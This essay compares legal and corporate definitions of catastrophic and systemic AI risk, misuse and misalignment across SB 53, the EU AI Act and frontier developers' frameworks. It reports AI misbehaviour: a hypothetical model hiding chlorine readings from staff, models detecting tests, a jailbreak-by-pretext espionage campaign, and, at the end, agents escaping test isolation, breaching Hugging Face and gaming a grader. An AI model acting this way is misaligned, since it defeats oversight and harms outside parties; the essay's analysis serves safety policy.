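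Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The act has the same reporting deadline as New York's law and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Illinois is the first state to mandate such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties under the act, so the audit may also miss risks outside the definition.

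These numbers may stay in place for a long time. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not adjust the $1 billion for inflation.

### Anthropic's compliance framework and its proposal

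On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework applies the statutory floor and the single-incident rule. As Anthropic described it that day, the framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also uses tiers to judge how far a model's capabilities have advanced in these areas. SB 53 allows tiers but does not require them, and lets the company set the boundaries between them.

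By July 2026, Anthropic was describing the framework as also covering harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. SB 53 does not require this. European rules probably explain the addition, since Anthropic also uses the framework to meet other legal requirements and the European Code of Practice obliges its signatories to consider harmful manipulation.

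The two Anthropic documents now differ in the risks they cover as well as in how they define "catastrophic". The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, but none of the thresholds in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy does.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their voluntary policies separate from their compliance frameworks. A large developer that breaks its compliance framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, so any ambitious promise in the framework becomes enforceable. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither rule applies to a voluntary policy. However, the act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them, so a false claim about a bioweapon risk in a voluntary policy could break the law if the risk met the act's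 definition of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic wants governments to go further than California has. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from June written mainly for the US federal government, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage". It gives no figures, but a footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53. Developers would have to test their models for four categories of risk:

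- biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three.

Anthropic chose these because it considers their potential harm severe, hard to reverse, and plausible with near-term AI systems. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which are in SB 53. It includes automated research, which is not among the kinds of conduct in SB 53. The proposal would also make developers report any theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt.

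The definition would matter more under this proposal than it does in California, because one option would let a government agency act against a company whose models still pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm after safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. A company facing a ban would have good reason to dispute what "significant" damage means, and the figures from SB 53 would then be more useful than the wording in the proposal's main text.

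### Five invented events under three definitions

The table applies SB 53 and the two voluntary definitions to five invented events. In all five, the risk was foreseeable and material, and a frontier model contributed materially to the harm. In the attack and the outbreak, the model gave expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. In the frauds, the model acted without human supervision.

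| Event | SB 53: catastrophic risk | OpenAI: severe harm | Anthropic's voluntary policy: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve-agent attack kills 60 people | Yes | No, too few casualties | Almost certainly not |
| A cyberattack causes $20 billion in losses and no deaths | Only if the model acted without meaningful oversight or evaded control, and over $1 billion of the loss was property | No, the loss is too small | Probably not, unless it destabilised global systems |
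| An outbreak from one released pathogen kills 5,000 people | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Someone manipulates a national election, with no deaths | No | No | Arguable, if the effects destabilised global systems |
| Ten thousand separate frauds cost victims $3 billion | No, there is no single incident | No, the total is too small | Almost certainly not |

The outbreak counts under SB 53 even if the deaths are spread over a year and several continents, because they would all arise from one release. It is unclear whether the outbreak counts under Anthropic's policy, because the policy sets no casualty figure and COVID-19, which it uses as a comparison, killed far more than 5,000 people.

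Election interference falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly because of the kind of harm it causes. Even if a model escaped its developer's control and ran the whole interference campaign by itself, it would not cause injury or loss of property. Adding election interference to the law's list of conduct would therefore not bring it under the definition unless legislators also added a new kind of harm.

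SB 53 covers more of these events than OpenAI's definition does, but changing the numbers can reverse that. If the frauds cost $300 billion instead of $3 billion, OpenAI's definition of severe harm would cover them, because its footnote does not require a single incident. SB 53 still would not, because although its threshold is much lower, it places more limits on how the harm can occur.

### The single-incident rule

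The frauds meet every part of California's definition except the requirement that the harm arise from a single incident. Theft by false pretense, which means obtaining property by deception, is on the list of crimes, no human supervised the model, and the victims together lost three times the required $1 billion. But each victim lost $300,000 on average, so no single fraud comes near the threshold. The same requirement would exclude sixty deaths if thirty poisoners each used a model's help to kill two people with a chemical weapon. It also excludes most gradual harms, since a decline in public health or trust seldom results from a single incident.

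SB 53 does not define "incident", so it is sometimes unclear whether harms count as one incident or several. A computer worm that spreads to ten thousand companies from one release is probably a single incident. Ten thousand frauds committed in one week by one program using one script might be too, if a court saw them as a single operation. Insurers have faced similar questions about the word "occurrence". After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, the leaseholder and its insurers fought over whether the two plane crashes were one occurrence or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, depending on which policy terms bound each one.

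The rule makes the law easier to enforce. A deadline of 15 days or 72 hours needs a starting point, and an explosion or a cyberattack usually provides one. When harm builds up over thousands of cases, a company might learn only years later, from a statistical study, that its model had contributed to more than fifty deaths. The attorney general would also have an easier task in court, because showing that a model helped with one attack requires evidence about that attack, whereas blaming it for a rise in fraud requires an estimate of how much fraud there would have been without it.

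A floor of fifty casualties would also be very low without the rule. Suppose a chatbot with 600 million users supervised machinery for some of them and occasionally escaped their control. If this killed one user in ten million each year, the sixty deaths would make the product a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense. Those deaths would matter, but they would resemble the toll from a dangerous household appliance more than a catastrophe. OpenAI needs such a rule less because its floor is in the thousands.

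These reasons support some limit on adding harms together, but they do not require a complete ban. Developers can see patterns across millions of conversations that individual victims and police forces cannot, so they are often best placed to notice ten thousand similar frauds. Not every report has to start from a sudden event, since California already asks for regular summaries of the risks from internal use. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact, so victims of fraud can still turn to those laws, but they generally deal with harm after it has happened and do not make a developer plan for it in a published framework.

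A legislature could cover the frauds without covering every popular chatbot by counting incidents together when they share a cause and occur within one year. If a single flaw in a model's safeguards had made all ten thousand frauds possible, their combined cost would then exceed the floor. Legislators would still have to define how similar the causes must be. They could exclude ordinary product accidents by setting a higher casualty floor for combined incidents.

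## What systemic risk means in European law, in finance and in company documents

The central term in European law is "systemic risk", and the law has neither the fifty-casualty minimum nor the single-incident rule of the American statutes. Economists and bank regulators had long used the term in a different sense. OpenAI uses it to cover both the European and Californian concepts, and the scientists who advise governments on AI give it yet another meaning.

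### Systemic risk in finance

A financial risk is systemic if trouble at one institution could spread to many others. EU law defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy (the firms and households that make and buy goods and services). *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a study of how the AI Act uses the concept, quotes this definition and gives the 2008 subprime mortgage crisis as a well-documented example.

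On September 15 of that year, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that investors considered about as safe as a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. The next day, the fund's share price fell below one dollar, the amount investors expected always to get back. Investors then withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds, including some that held no Lehman debt. Those funds had been making short-term loans to ordinary companies, so businesses that had nothing to do with mortgages struggled to borrow for wages and supplies.

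Institutions can also fail together without one failure causing another. Before 2008 many banks had bought similar mortgage securities, so falling house prices hit them all at once. Carey cites a definition by Kaufman and Scott that covers this case too. They define systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as shown by most or all of its parts moving together.

In finance, a large loss is systemic only if it threatens the wider financial system. When a trader's unauthorised bets bankrupted the British merchant bank Barings in 1995, the Bank of England let it fail because it judged that other banks could withstand the collapse.

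### The definition in the AI Act

The EU added systemic risk to the AI Act late in the drafting, when ChatGPT had made general-purpose models impossible to ignore. Under Article 3(65), as adopted in 2024, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
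- It can spread "at scale across the value chain".

That wording predates *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation.

Under the EU AI Act, capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The independent experts who led the drafting of the accompanying safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission to update the threshold or to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models.

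However, a model that can help design a nerve agent today will still be able to do so in 2028, when it may be far from the most advanced. On a strict reading of the Act's definition, the danger would then no longer be systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the Act for tying its definition to the most advanced models, partly because the definition may be out of date before regulators can enforce it. The condition is easier to defend on grounds of marginal risk, which is also the basis of DeepSeek's tiers.

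The model must also be general-purpose, which could exclude some dangerous specialized models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, which designs proteins, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, but that its status is doubtful because the Act requires "significant generality" without saying whether generality within one field is enough. Reading that phrase to require human language would exclude a biology model, although biological weapons are among the risks that the EU worries about most. In the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecule as general-purpose, because people can adapt them to many tasks.

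**Impact on the market and on people.** Under the Act, a risk can qualify as systemic because of a model's reach alone, without any of the five listed harms. But the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a model's popularity by itself should not be enough.

The market condition probably exists because the EU adopted the Act largely under its authority to regulate the internal market. If someone used a model to manipulate a national election, that would harm society, but the developer might argue that the condition was not met because trade had continued as before. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* proposes dropping the condition and relying on the list of harms, which would remove that argument.

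The Act's list of harms covers much more than deaths and property damage. It includes harm to fundamental rights protected by EU law, such as privacy, free expression and protection from discrimination. A model can violate any of these without physically injuring anyone. The Act also sets no minimum number of victims.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to risks that can propagate along the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model to the companies that build products on it and then to their customers. A flaw in a model might spread through medical software to hundreds of hospitals. This part of the definition is the closest to systemic risk in finance, though the harm travels from one supplier down to many users, whereas banks can pass losses to each other. More fundamentally, Carey points out that financial systemic risk arises inside the financial system, while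 the AI Act's version also covers harm that arises when models interact with society, such as the erosion of democratic processes.

### The Code of Practice

Article 3(65) names no particular dangers. For those, developers can turn to the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

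- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to acquire or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

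None of the four has a minimum severity. A signatory must assess biological risk even if a likely attack would kill only forty people, although it may consider the expected death toll when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They begin by listing risks that might qualify under the Act's five kinds of harm. The Code gives examples to draw on, ranging from major accidents, privacy and discrimination to economic security, concentration of power and non-human welfare. The company then analyses each candidate. The Act's three conditions are essential, and the Code adds six features that count in favour of treating a risk as systemic:

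- it grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise quickly;
- it can set off other risks or chain reactions;
- it is hard or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Chain reactions, which are central to systemic risk in finance, are thus only a contributing feature in the Code.

Suppose a company is considering whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. Public mental health is among the Code's examples, the chatbot has 100 million users, and other companies sell companion apps built on the same model. But people also became attached to much weaker chatbots, so the company might conclude that the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it out. A critic could reply that a more capable model holds people's attention better, which worsens their dependence. Both positions seem reasonable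 under the Code.

Carey objects that the Act leaves too much of this decision to the companies it regulates. The Code provides a check by requiring signatories to give the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of approving it. For the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, but for risks they identify themselves, they may use other criteria if such tiers are unsuitable.

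### Systemic risk as the result of widespread use

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose expert panel includes nominees from more than thirty countries and international organisations, sorts risks by how the harm comes about into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues call a risk systemic if it arises from the use of highly capable AI throughout society, and they note that the EU uses the term differently.

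Bengio and colleagues do not class any of the four risks specified in the European Code as systemic. They put weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The two systemic risks in the 2026 edition of their International AI Safety Report are disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy. They found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They also cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

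Neither risk requires a criminal or a faulty model. When a company replaces a junior copywriter with a chatbot, the chatbot may work as intended, but harm comes from thousands of companies doing the same within a few years. Mass unemployment could arguably count as harm to society as a whole under the AI Act, and the Code mentions economic security, but the developer itself would have to identify the risk.

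The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, also had a section about dependence on a few AI providers. Developing a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can afford it, and banks, hospitals and other critical services may all rely on the same few models. The report warned that a problem with one model could then make whole sectors fail, and found little research on how to predict or prevent this. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no separate section on the subject.

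Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) used the EU's definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* but listed many more risks than the Code does. They searched academic databases, selected 86 of 1,781 documents, and sorted the risks they found into 13 categories, along with 50 sources that contribute to those risks. The categories include loss of control and weapons, but also discrimination, environmental damage, concentration of power and harm to animals. Labour disruption falls under a category for the economy. Dependence on particular providers is listed as a source because it can lead to harm without being harmful in itself, as when a hospital buys all its software from one supplier and that supplier later fails.

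The list is long partly because Uuk and colleagues searched for terms such as "catastrophic risk", "existential harm" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk". Their categories are therefore better evidence of which large-scale harms academics discuss than of what academics mean by "systemic". They also did not judge how plausible the risks were. They say that systemic risks from AI are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than sudden events. If so, these risks usually develop differently from the bank runs of 2008.

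### OpenAI's combined definition

OpenAI's compliance framework for California and Europe, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. Its own definition "includes" foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, among them the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

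Most of OpenAI's wording comes from SB 53, but the California statute also counts serious injuries. A chemical attack that killed ten people and left two hundred with permanent lung damage would exceed the statute's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. The omission probably makes no legal difference, because OpenAI adopts the statute's concept in its introduction and cannot reduce its legal duties by paraphrasing the law. OpenAI's definition could also cover other harms, since the word "includes" makes the figure an example of what counts, not a minimum. Outsiders can therefore be sure that an incident with sixty deaths counts, but they cannot tell how far below fifty a harm could fall and still be systemic.

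OpenAI now has two thresholds for "severe harm". In its Preparedness Framework the phrase implies thousands of casualties, but in its Frontier Governance Framework fifty-one deaths are enough. Readers of a safety report that uses the phrase have to check which framework OpenAI is applying.

The merged definition omits more from its European side. OpenAI uses the same four categories that the Code specifies, but the phrase "fundamental rights" does not appear in its document. The Code's description of harmful manipulation mentions both democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics such as race or religion. OpenAI keeps election interference and the undermining of democratic processes but omits the rights. Its document therefore covers harm to society mainly under manipulation, the category for which OpenAI has yet to define capability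 tiers.

A model that employers across Europe use to screen job applicants might consistently rank people with foreign names lower. This could violate the fundamental rights of millions of people, so under the Code a signatory should at least consider whether the risk is systemic. The risk fits none of OpenAI's four categories, and OpenAI names no other candidates, though it describes in general terms how it identifies risks. The public document summarizes a fuller framework that OpenAI prepares under the Code, and that framework may deal with discrimination.

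OpenAI's omission of fundamental rights was a choice, because a company can combine the two laws and still include them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary developer, also draws on both the Code and SB 53, but it defines systemic risks by all five kinds of harm in the AI Act and includes a procedure for selecting risks beyond the usual four. METR does not present the template as ideal or guarantee that it complies with either law.

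The merger also broadened the loss-of-control category. SB 53 separates models that evade control from models that commit crimes such as extortion without supervision, but OpenAI puts both in this category. If a criminal told a model to extort money from hospitals and left it to work alone, the model would be obeying its user, and the developer might still be able to shut it down. This would hardly be a loss of control under the Code, but OpenAI could count it as one.

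### A fault in a shared model

Suppose hospitals, banks and freight companies across Europe buy software from dozens of suppliers, but nearly all of it runs on the same AI model. One Monday the model's developer releases an update with an undetected fault. The model sometimes ignores the decimal comma, which most European countries use instead of a point, so it reads 2,5 milligrams as 25. Pharmacies dispense the wrong doses, banks block legitimate payments, and warehouses send out the wrong quantities. By the time the developer withdraws the update on Thursday, twelve people have died and businesses have lost $4 billion, mostly in income.

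In the financial sense, the fault is a systemic risk only if it threatens the financial system. The blocked payments could do that if they left banks unable to pay each other, but the deaths in hospitals would not count. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system, has identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. The paper compares a market in which every firm relies on one model to a monoculture, where a single disease can destroy the entire crop.

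The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that several banks that rely on one model may make similar choices. This could cause harm even if the model isn't faulty. If it advised them all to sell the same bonds on the same morning, the price could collapse, even though the advice would have been sensible for any one bank. Banks were exposed in much the same way in 2008, when they held similar mortgage securities.

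Under the AI Act, the decimal fault easily meets two of the conditions. It harms public health and disrupts the market, and it spreads from the developer through software suppliers to their customers. But misreading a comma is not a high-impact capability, and a much weaker model with the same customers could have done the same damage. However, Recital 110 in the Act's preamble lists disruptions of critical sectors among the possible systemic risks and treats a model's reach and reliability as relevant. The Code likewise counts poor reliability and the number of business users as sources of systemic risk. Arguably, pharmacies also trusted the model with prescriptions only because it was so capable.

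The risk probably qualifies, but a developer could reasonably argue that it does not, because a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it. None of the Code's four specified risks covers the fault, so the developer would have to identify it on its own. Carey also sees a gap between the Act's rules for models and its separate rules for the systems that companies build with them. A system that exposes users to the harm may escape close oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. The Code narrows this gap by asking developers to consider the software into which others may integrate their models, where this is reasonably foreseeable.

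The case fits the *International AI Safety Report* most easily. The report would presumably class the faulty update itself as a malfunction, but so many organisations fail at once only because they all depend on the same model. The 2025 edition describes that dependence as a systemic risk.

The $4 billion might exceed OpenAI's floor if "losses" includes lost income, but the fault fits none of OpenAI's four categories. Loss of control comes closest, but the developer could withdraw the update as soon as it found the problem. Even if a hundred people had died, the event would not clearly fall under any risk that OpenAI says it assesses as part of the framework. SB 53 would not cover it either, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit anything like a crime or evade anyone's control.

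A hospital or bank could prepare for the fault by keeping a second supplier, but the backup would be useless if it ran on the same model. *The AI Resilience Gap* notes that no single firm can fully observe how closely its risks are tied to those of the rest of its sector. The model's developer can estimate how much would stop working at once better than any of its customers can, because it knows who its direct customers are, though not always who their customers are.

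## Intended misuse and unintended harm

The decimal-comma fault caused wrong doses that nobody intended. If a criminal had used the same model to cause them on purpose, just as many people might have died, but the developer would have needed different safeguards to prevent it. Developers therefore tend to treat misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm intentionally, separately from harm that nobody intends.

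### Who intends the harm

Suppose an AI model helps to run a town's waterworks, and one night it adds so much chlorine that hundreds of people fall ill. Any of these stories could explain it:

- An employee with a grudge told the model to raise the dose.
- A gang stole the model's weights and used its private copy to break into the waterworks' controls.
- An engineer at the AI company secretly trained the model to raise the dose on a certain date.
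- Training had rewarded the model for low bacteria counts, so it kept adding chlorine and hid the readings from staff who would have stopped it.
- A sensor broke, and the model relied on its false reading.

The employee, the gang and the engineer all intended the harm, so their cases are misuse. The engineer's case would be the hardest to recognise as misuse, because staff at the waterworks would see a model disobeying its instructions and might blame a mistake in training.

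The model that hides its readings is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims or acts in ways its developer and user did not intend. Taken literally, this definition also covers the model with the broken sensor, since nobody intended it to poison anyone. Most people would call that an accident, a harm that results from an error and serves no person's or model's aim. Staff can return the dose to normal by replacing the sensor, but if they block one of the misaligned model's ways of adding chlorine, it may find another.

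Philosophers disagree about whether a model can intend anything. Developers can leave that question open, because a model that keeps finding new ways to raise its score requires the same precautions whether or not it has intentions in the human sense.

Loss of control is people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It differs from misalignment, which concerns how the model behaves. If staff discover that a model has been hiding readings and switch it off, the model was misaligned but they never lost control of it. If a gang steals a copy of a model, the copy may do exactly what the gang wants, but the developer can no longer change it or turn it off.

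### Where three developers draw the line

Google DeepMind defines misuse in a footnote as the risk of "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". An exfiltrated model is a stolen one, so the definition covers people who steal a model as well as those who use a deployed one. It probably covers Google DeepMind's own staff too, but the company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by them for now. It classes weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as misuse.

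Google DeepMind's framework covers misalignment in a separate part, together with models that speed up AI research. In April 2026, the company added a level for misalignment, which a model reaches when it can learn enough about its own situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. This is a Tracked Capability Level, which is meant for significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind expects misalignment to become severe at higher levels, where models greatly accelerate AI research or automate it. A misaligned model that ran a power grid but was bad at AI research would therefore not reach any of the company's critical thresholds for misalignment, however much damage it could do.

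Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. Together, these features must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently".

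The last phrase brings some harm that people intend into the category of misalignment. Someone directs a system deliberately if they train it to commit sabotage, as the engineer did, and inadvertently if they reward it for the wrong thing. Anthropic therefore classifies harm by whether the AI system carries it out itself, regardless of who wanted it. Its August 2026 Risk Report still treats the two cases separately, with one argument about "deliberately engineered misalignment" and others about unplanned misalignment. The report also distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that depends on context, which tests are more likely to miss.

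A model can meet Anthropic's threshold without being misaligned, because access and ability are enough. The model's tendencies matter when the company argues that sabotage will not happen. Similarly, the waterworks should take precautions as soon as the model controls the chlorine and could hide what it does, even if the model is not misaligned.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines loss of control in much the same way, but adds two examples. One is a model that evades the controls of its developer or user. The other is a model that does something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. These crimes are the ones listed in SB 53.

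Those crimes depend on the perpetrator's state of mind. Poisoning a water supply in order to kill is murder, but killing people by carelessly poisoning it is usually a lesser crime, such as manslaughter, which is not on the list. If the misaligned model's chlorine killed ten people, a lawyer would have to ask whether a human who behaved the same way would have intended the deaths or known they would follow. The model's written reasoning, if there were any, might help answer this. OpenAI's other criterion, whether the model evaded control, is easier to apply because it depends on what the model did.

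OpenAI lists misalignment, deception and self-improvement as possible sources of loss of control. Its tiers for this risk measure ability, as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds do. A Tier 2 model, for example, performs complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI still calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

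### Different harms, different safeguards

A developer can reduce misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting access to its most dangerous abilities, closing the accounts of people who break the rules, and protecting the weights from theft. Refusals would not stop the misaligned model at the waterworks, because nobody asked it to poison anyone. To reduce unintended harm, a developer needs to test how the model behaves when it has a chance to cheat, monitor its reasoning and actions, and limit what it can do without approval. The waterworks could, for instance, cap the dose with a valve that the model cannot adjust.

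The two sets of safeguards also apply at different times. Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to reduce misuse risk to an acceptable level before it releases a model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use the model. For misalignment, the same duty also covers high-risk internal use, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. The timing differs because a terrorist usually cannot use a model before its release, whereas a misaligned model can do harm as soon as employees give it access to their systems. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also applies to some models in internal use, but only for the risk that they get around oversight.

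Competitors' models also matter more for misuse than for misalignment. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that could help with a weapon, it may consider the marginal risk, including whether other public models already offer the same help with weaker safeguards. Its framework does not list this consideration for misalignment, where it would make little sense because a competitor's unreliable model does not make a model used at a waterworks any safer.

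Anthropic says it cannot guarantee success against weapons-related misuse because it faces "continually adaptive attackers", or against misalignment because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

Some safeguards protect against both misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind notes that securing model weights also guards against a model copying itself out of the company, and a log of everything a model does can reveal a criminal user as well as a misaligned model. The distinction between misuse and unintended harm mainly affects which additional safeguards a company requires and what triggers them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, notes that cybersecurity is the only category in version 2 of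 the framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment. AI self-improvement does not trigger them, although Anthropic thinks catastrophic sabotage in the near term is most likely to occur in AI companies' own research. OpenAI's announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards among the categories for further research.

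OpenAI has since put much more weight on unintended harm. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company combines alignment, monitoring, sandboxes (isolated test environments), and controls on the surrounding system. It relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, and now trains frontier models without live internet access. To find weaknesses in the containment, it also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

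### Classifications with more than two categories

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe accepted misuse and accidents as categories but thought the two left too much out. They used "accident" broadly, for any harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, so it would include harm from a misaligned model as well as from a broken sensor. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as a criminal's instruction or an engineer's error. They added a third category, structure, for how AI changes people's incentives and circumstances, and how existing incentives shape the way people build and use AI.

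One of their examples is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency braking, reportedly because brakes that reacted too often would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Although the crash looked like an accident caused by faulty technology, better sensors alone would not have removed that pressure. Structural harm can also arise when every system works and every person behaves reasonably, as in a gradual decline of trust in institutions.

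*TASRA* (2023), by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, sorts risks that could harm society as a whole into six types. The type depends on whether anyone in particular is responsible for creating the technology, whether its creators expected it to have a large effect, whether they foresaw the harm, and whether they intended it.

| Type | The creators' position | Example |
|---|---|---|
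| Diffusion of responsibility | No identifiable person or group is responsible | Many companies' automated systems together cause harm that none of them controls |
| Bigger than expected | They did not expect a large effect on society | A research prototype leaks and spreads |
| Worse than expected | They expected a large effect, but a good one | A popular product turns out to be harmful |
| Wilful indifference | They knew of the harm and accepted it as a side effect | A company keeps a profitable product that damages users' mental health |
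| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals intended the harm | Terrorists build or adapt a system for an attack |
| State weaponisation | A state intended the harm | An army or police force uses AI against a population |

Only the two kinds of weaponisation correspond closely to misuse. The other four types are unintended in the ordinary sense, but they call for different remedies. A company needs better tests if it did not foresee a harm, but if it foresaw the harm and went ahead, someone needs the power to stop it. Misalignment is not a separate type because Critch and Russell classify harms by what people did. Harm from a misaligned model could fall under any of the six types, depending on whether its makers could have known about the danger and what they did about it.

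### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of important decisions in each attack.

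The human operators intended the espionage but hid this from Claude by telling it that it was helping a legitimate security company test its clients' defences. Claude therefore did roughly what its users wanted, which broke its developer's rules. This is misuse under Google DeepMind's definition because a threat actor used a deployed model to cause harm, although theft from a few organisations might not be severe enough to meet Google DeepMind's cyber threshold.

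Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold that covers the espionage campaign. It sets none for cyberattacks, and its threshold for misaligned systems covers only sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic handled the campaign under its ordinary rules for users and closed the group's accounts.

Under OpenAI's compliance framework, the campaign fits more naturally in the cyber category, which covers models that enable large, sophisticated attacks. It could also count as loss of control, because Claude did much of the work unaided and a person who took the same secrets might be guilty of theft. But that label would be misleading, because the operators could still direct Claude and Anthropic was able to cut them off.

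### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many copies of the models worked as separate agents, and the tests were supposed to run in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages through an internal server and reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700 taking part in the attack.

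OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack software, but only inside the test. The test measured this skill with weaker safeguards than those in OpenAI's public products, and staff did not intend the agents to use it for the intrusion. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says that no human directed them.

The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But because they had read a public description of the test, they expected the grader to check how they had reached the answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the further intrusion did not raise their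 scores. METR likewise concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

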